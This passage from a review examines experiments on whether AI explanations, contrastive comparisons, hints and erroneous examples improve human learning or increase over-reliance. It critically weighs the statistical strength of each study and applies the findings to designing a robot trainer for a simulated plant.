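In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people online to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of AI help or none, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

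One group got one-sided explanations, which gave only the advantages of the recommended exercise. The other explanations compared it with an alternative, which was the exercise people would probably choose, a random exercise, or the one the participant had just chosen. For example, if a character wanted both muscle and flexibility, the AI might say that resistance training builds more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

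| Help during practice | Right answers on the later test |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% |
| Comparison with the participant's own choice, after she had chosen | 43% |
| Comparison with the choice people would probably make | 47% |

These scores are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. All three groups that got comparisons did significantly better than the group without help. Comparisons with a probable choice also led to significantly better scores than one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), but comparisons with the participant's own choice did not.

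The group that chose first is the closest on-screen parallel to the contrastive groups at the plant, yet it did better than people who worked alone. The different result has at least three likely reasons. First, people who chose exercises alone seem to have learned almost nothing from practice. They got 31% right in the middle block and 32% on the test, probably because they weren't told whether their answers were right, whereas at the plant the gauges moved after every action.

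Second, everyone practised on 14 questions, however long they took, so reading explanations did not reduce the amount of practice they got. Third, the explanations contained facts that people could use on the test, such as what pilates does for the body. The plant robot's reasons were less useful on its test.

The benefit was fairly small. The difference between 32% and 47% on a five-question test is three-quarters of a question, and people took the test straight after practising. The comparison with no help may also be biased. The researchers removed people who scored below 20% with the AI's help, but they don't mention doing the same for people working alone. Judging from their statistics, only 87 people remained in the group without help, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others. Adjusting for the first five answers would correct for some of this bias, and the bias should matter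 much less when comparing one explanation with another.

Choosing first did not reduce over-reliance here. When the AI was wrong, people gave its answer 59% of the time if they had chosen first, and 58% of the time if they immediately saw a one-sided explanation or a comparison with a probable choice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that criticism of a person's own choice is especially persuasive, which could cancel out the benefit of thinking first. People who chose first also felt less competent than people in the other groups that had help. A robot that criticises a learner's choice aloud could have the same problem, or perhaps a worse one.

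### A reason without a recommendation

A robot could also give a reason and leave the learner to work out what to do. At the plant, it might say that the water level is at 25 or below without suggesting that she add water.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this on a screen. They mainly wanted to build a program that chose which kind of help to show each person. In the second of two evaluation experiments, 964 people chose between two sets of exercises for fictional characters. Some always saw a recommendation with an explanation. Others always saw only the explanation, for example, that swimming suits people with osteoporosis because it is low-impact.

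Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04). They also over-relied on the AI more, meaning they chose the wrong set more often when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04). The researchers did not find both effects among people with a high need for cognition.

The learning result is weak. The reported F of 3.22 would give a p-value of about 0.07 by the method the researchers seem to have used for the first experiment. They also found no significant differences in learning when they compared all six kinds of support in the second experiment, including the ones their program chose.

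Still, the two results together suggest that a lack of thinking doesn't fully explain why people over-rely. If it did, help that made people think harder should both improve learning and reduce over-reliance.

Both could increase because, when the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but unhelpful. Suppose a character wants to become more flexible, and the choice is between two sets of exercises, pilates and yoga or running and rope skipping. The AI might recommend the second set and explain that running would work the character as hard as she could manage. Someone could think carefully about this, learn something about running and still choose the wrong set. Counting wrong choices would not distinguish this person from someone who chose the same set without thinking and learned nothing.

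In the first experiment, with 316 people, Buçinca and colleagues found almost no correlation between over-reliance and learning (0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.12). But each person answered only six test questions and saw at most six wrong suggestions, and such short measures can make a moderate relationship hard to detect.

When the AI was wrong and a person had received any help from it, the researchers also counted every wrong answer as over-reliance, even if the person would have chosen wrongly alone. They acknowledge that people may have taken a favourable fact about one exercise as a recommendation. If a robot says only that the water is low, a learner who already knows that adding water is the usual response could also take this as a recommendation.

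Making learners at the plant think harder may therefore not make them switch to the robot's action less often. The exercise experiments used on-screen text, but this point should apply equally to a robot.

In an earlier stage of the project, when advice was optional, people with a low need for cognition asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need. A robot that waits for questions may therefore give some learners very little help. That might not matter at the plant, where practice alone worked well, but it could matter for a rule that learners are unlikely to discover themselves.

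### What do reasons add to predictions?

Unlike the plant experiment, *Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) included a group that got advice without reasons. On a screen, 458 people predicted the next symbol over 80 trials, where the symbols followed a fixed sequence with some random variation. For the first 40 trials, people had an AI's predictions with explanations, its predictions alone, or no AI. Everyone did the last 40 trials without the AI.

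People learned faster with explanations than with predictions alone or no AI, and explanations also helped them recover after the AI was gone. The benefits for learning were much smaller on harder sequences.

This is some of the better evidence that reasons can teach people more than advice alone, because it includes a long period without help. But recovery from losing the AI could only be measured in people who had used it, so better recovery doesn't show that they ended up ahead of people who had practised alone from the start.

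The result probably carries over best to robots that teach simple, repeated patterns. A learner can reuse an explanation of one pattern, whereas at the plant she must combine eight features, and the effect of an action depends on the current state. Listening to a spoken reason may also take longer than reading one, which matters when practice time is limited. The benefits were also smaller on harder sequences, which is another reason not to expect the same improvement at the plant.

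### Hints instead of answers

The school trial in which an open chatbot lowered later test scores also included a tutor that gave hints without directly revealing the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared both with practice without AI. The researchers assigned the kind of help at random. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in a large Turkish high school, where about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

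KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports these results, compared with students who practised without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

For every ten practice problems solved by students working alone, students with the open chatbot solved about 15 and students with the tutor about 23. But the students with the tutor did no better on the test than those who had worked alone.

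Students who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication from the university where several of the researchers work. They would therefore have been poor judges of when to stop asking for help.

A robot that names an action at every step is more like the open chatbot than the tutor, although the robot at the plant made learners choose an action first. The school experiment suggests that replacing the robot's suggestions with hints could prevent some harm, but it gives no reason to expect that learners with hints would do better than the self-taught group.

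Written help can improve learning on some mathematics problems compared with no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which help written by ChatGPT led to a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help. Help written by human tutors did not produce a statistically significant gain, but it was not significantly worse than ChatGPT's. This does not establish that the two are equivalent, as the title claims, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

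Help raised test scores in only one of the two experiments. Both taught mathematics on screens, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The learners may have differed in what they could work out on their own, and the help itself may have differed too. Neither result shows whether a hint would teach more if a robot spoke it.

### Learning from a mistake without making it

Erroneous examples are wrong answers that learners explain and correct. They give learners some experience of failure without waiting for them to make their own mistakes. Classroom studies have found that these examples can improve later test scores. Self-explanation means putting one's own reasoning into words.

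In her thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested both methods for teaching people how a robot behaves. The simulated robots moved around small grids on a screen. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package, with penalties for each move and for crossing mud. The mud appeared as yellow squares so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about mud.

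Everyone first watched the robot take its best routes. One group then predicted its route on new maps, and a second group did the same but also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the correct route and explained it. The wrong routes were based on mistakes people often made in an earlier study, such as cutting through the mud when going around was the better route. Anyone who answered incorrectly then saw the right route.

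Thirty-nine people took a test after training, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups that explained their answers or corrected mistakes gave slightly more correct routes on the second test than on the first, while the group that only predicted routes gave fewer. Narayan suggests in the abstract that explaining answers and correcting mistakes improved retention.

But the difference in how the groups changed was far from significant (p = 0.59), and the results supported none of Narayan's six predictions. The self-explanation group also shrank from 13 people to eight before the second test, so its average depends on the few who were willing to return. Narayan estimates that a better test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40.

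People who explained their answers in terms of costs and rewards tended to predict routes better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the goal. Thinking about costs may have helped them, or they may have given better explanations because they already understood the robot. Only two people mostly copied examples, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

Even a clear benefit might not carry over to the plant. Narayan's participants were learning to predict a robot's choices, whereas learners at the plant had to predict what their own actions would do. Everyone in her study also received demonstrations, so nobody learned alone. The method would be easy to adapt, though. The robot could show a learner a run in which someone lowered the regulatory rods while the water was low, then ask what went wrong and what to do instead.

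The French study by Tarakli and colleagues comes closer to testing this with a physical robot. Children judged the robot's answers, but they didn't have to explain the mistakes.

### What could a robot trainer do?

A robot could use several of these methods in one session, but the evidence for each is uneven.

| What the robot could do | Evidence from screens | Tested with a robot? |
|---|---|---|
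| Wait before giving advice | A 30-second wait was one of the designs that reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment. | No. The plant robot spoke only when asked, but nobody compared it with one that spoke unprompted. |
| Ask the learner to choose first | This reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment but not in the exercise experiment. | No. Everyone with help at the plant had to choose first. |
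| Give hints instead of answers | Students with hints did as well on a test as students who practised alone. | Partly. People did better straight after a robot's hints in the Swahili task, but took no test without it. |
| Let the learner fail safely | Correcting someone else's mistakes had no clear effect in Narayan's study. | Not directly. The self-taught group at the plant failed more and learned more, but had no robot. |
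| Withdraw help | People recovered better from losing an AI if it had explained its predictions. | Partly. Belgiovine and colleagues removed help with a virtual pendulum, but had no group that practised without help. |

At the plant, the robot might say nothing for the first ten minutes while the learner finds out what damages the reactor. Then, before she confirms an action, it could ask her to predict how the gauges will change, and comment only after they have moved. If she still doesn't understand, it could point out a gauge to watch or explain how two features are connected. It could speak less often as her predictions improve and stay silent for the last ten minutes.

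None of these experiments tested whether asking learners to predict the gauge movements helps them learn. It seems worth trying because they would practise what the scenario questions asked them to do. If the gauges moved differently, learners would also have a specific mistake to explain.

The robot's questions would take time too. Spending six minutes of a half-hour session on them would be worthwhile only if she learned more than she would from six minutes of trying things out. Personalising the hints would not guarantee this, since personalised task hints in the Swahili experiment did not seem to improve the next attempt.

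Letting people fail also requires a task where failure does little harm. On a simulator, the robot can let the learner run the steam generator dry and then ask her why it happened. With real equipment, it would have to stop her before she caused damage, or let her practise the dangerous cases on a simulator first.
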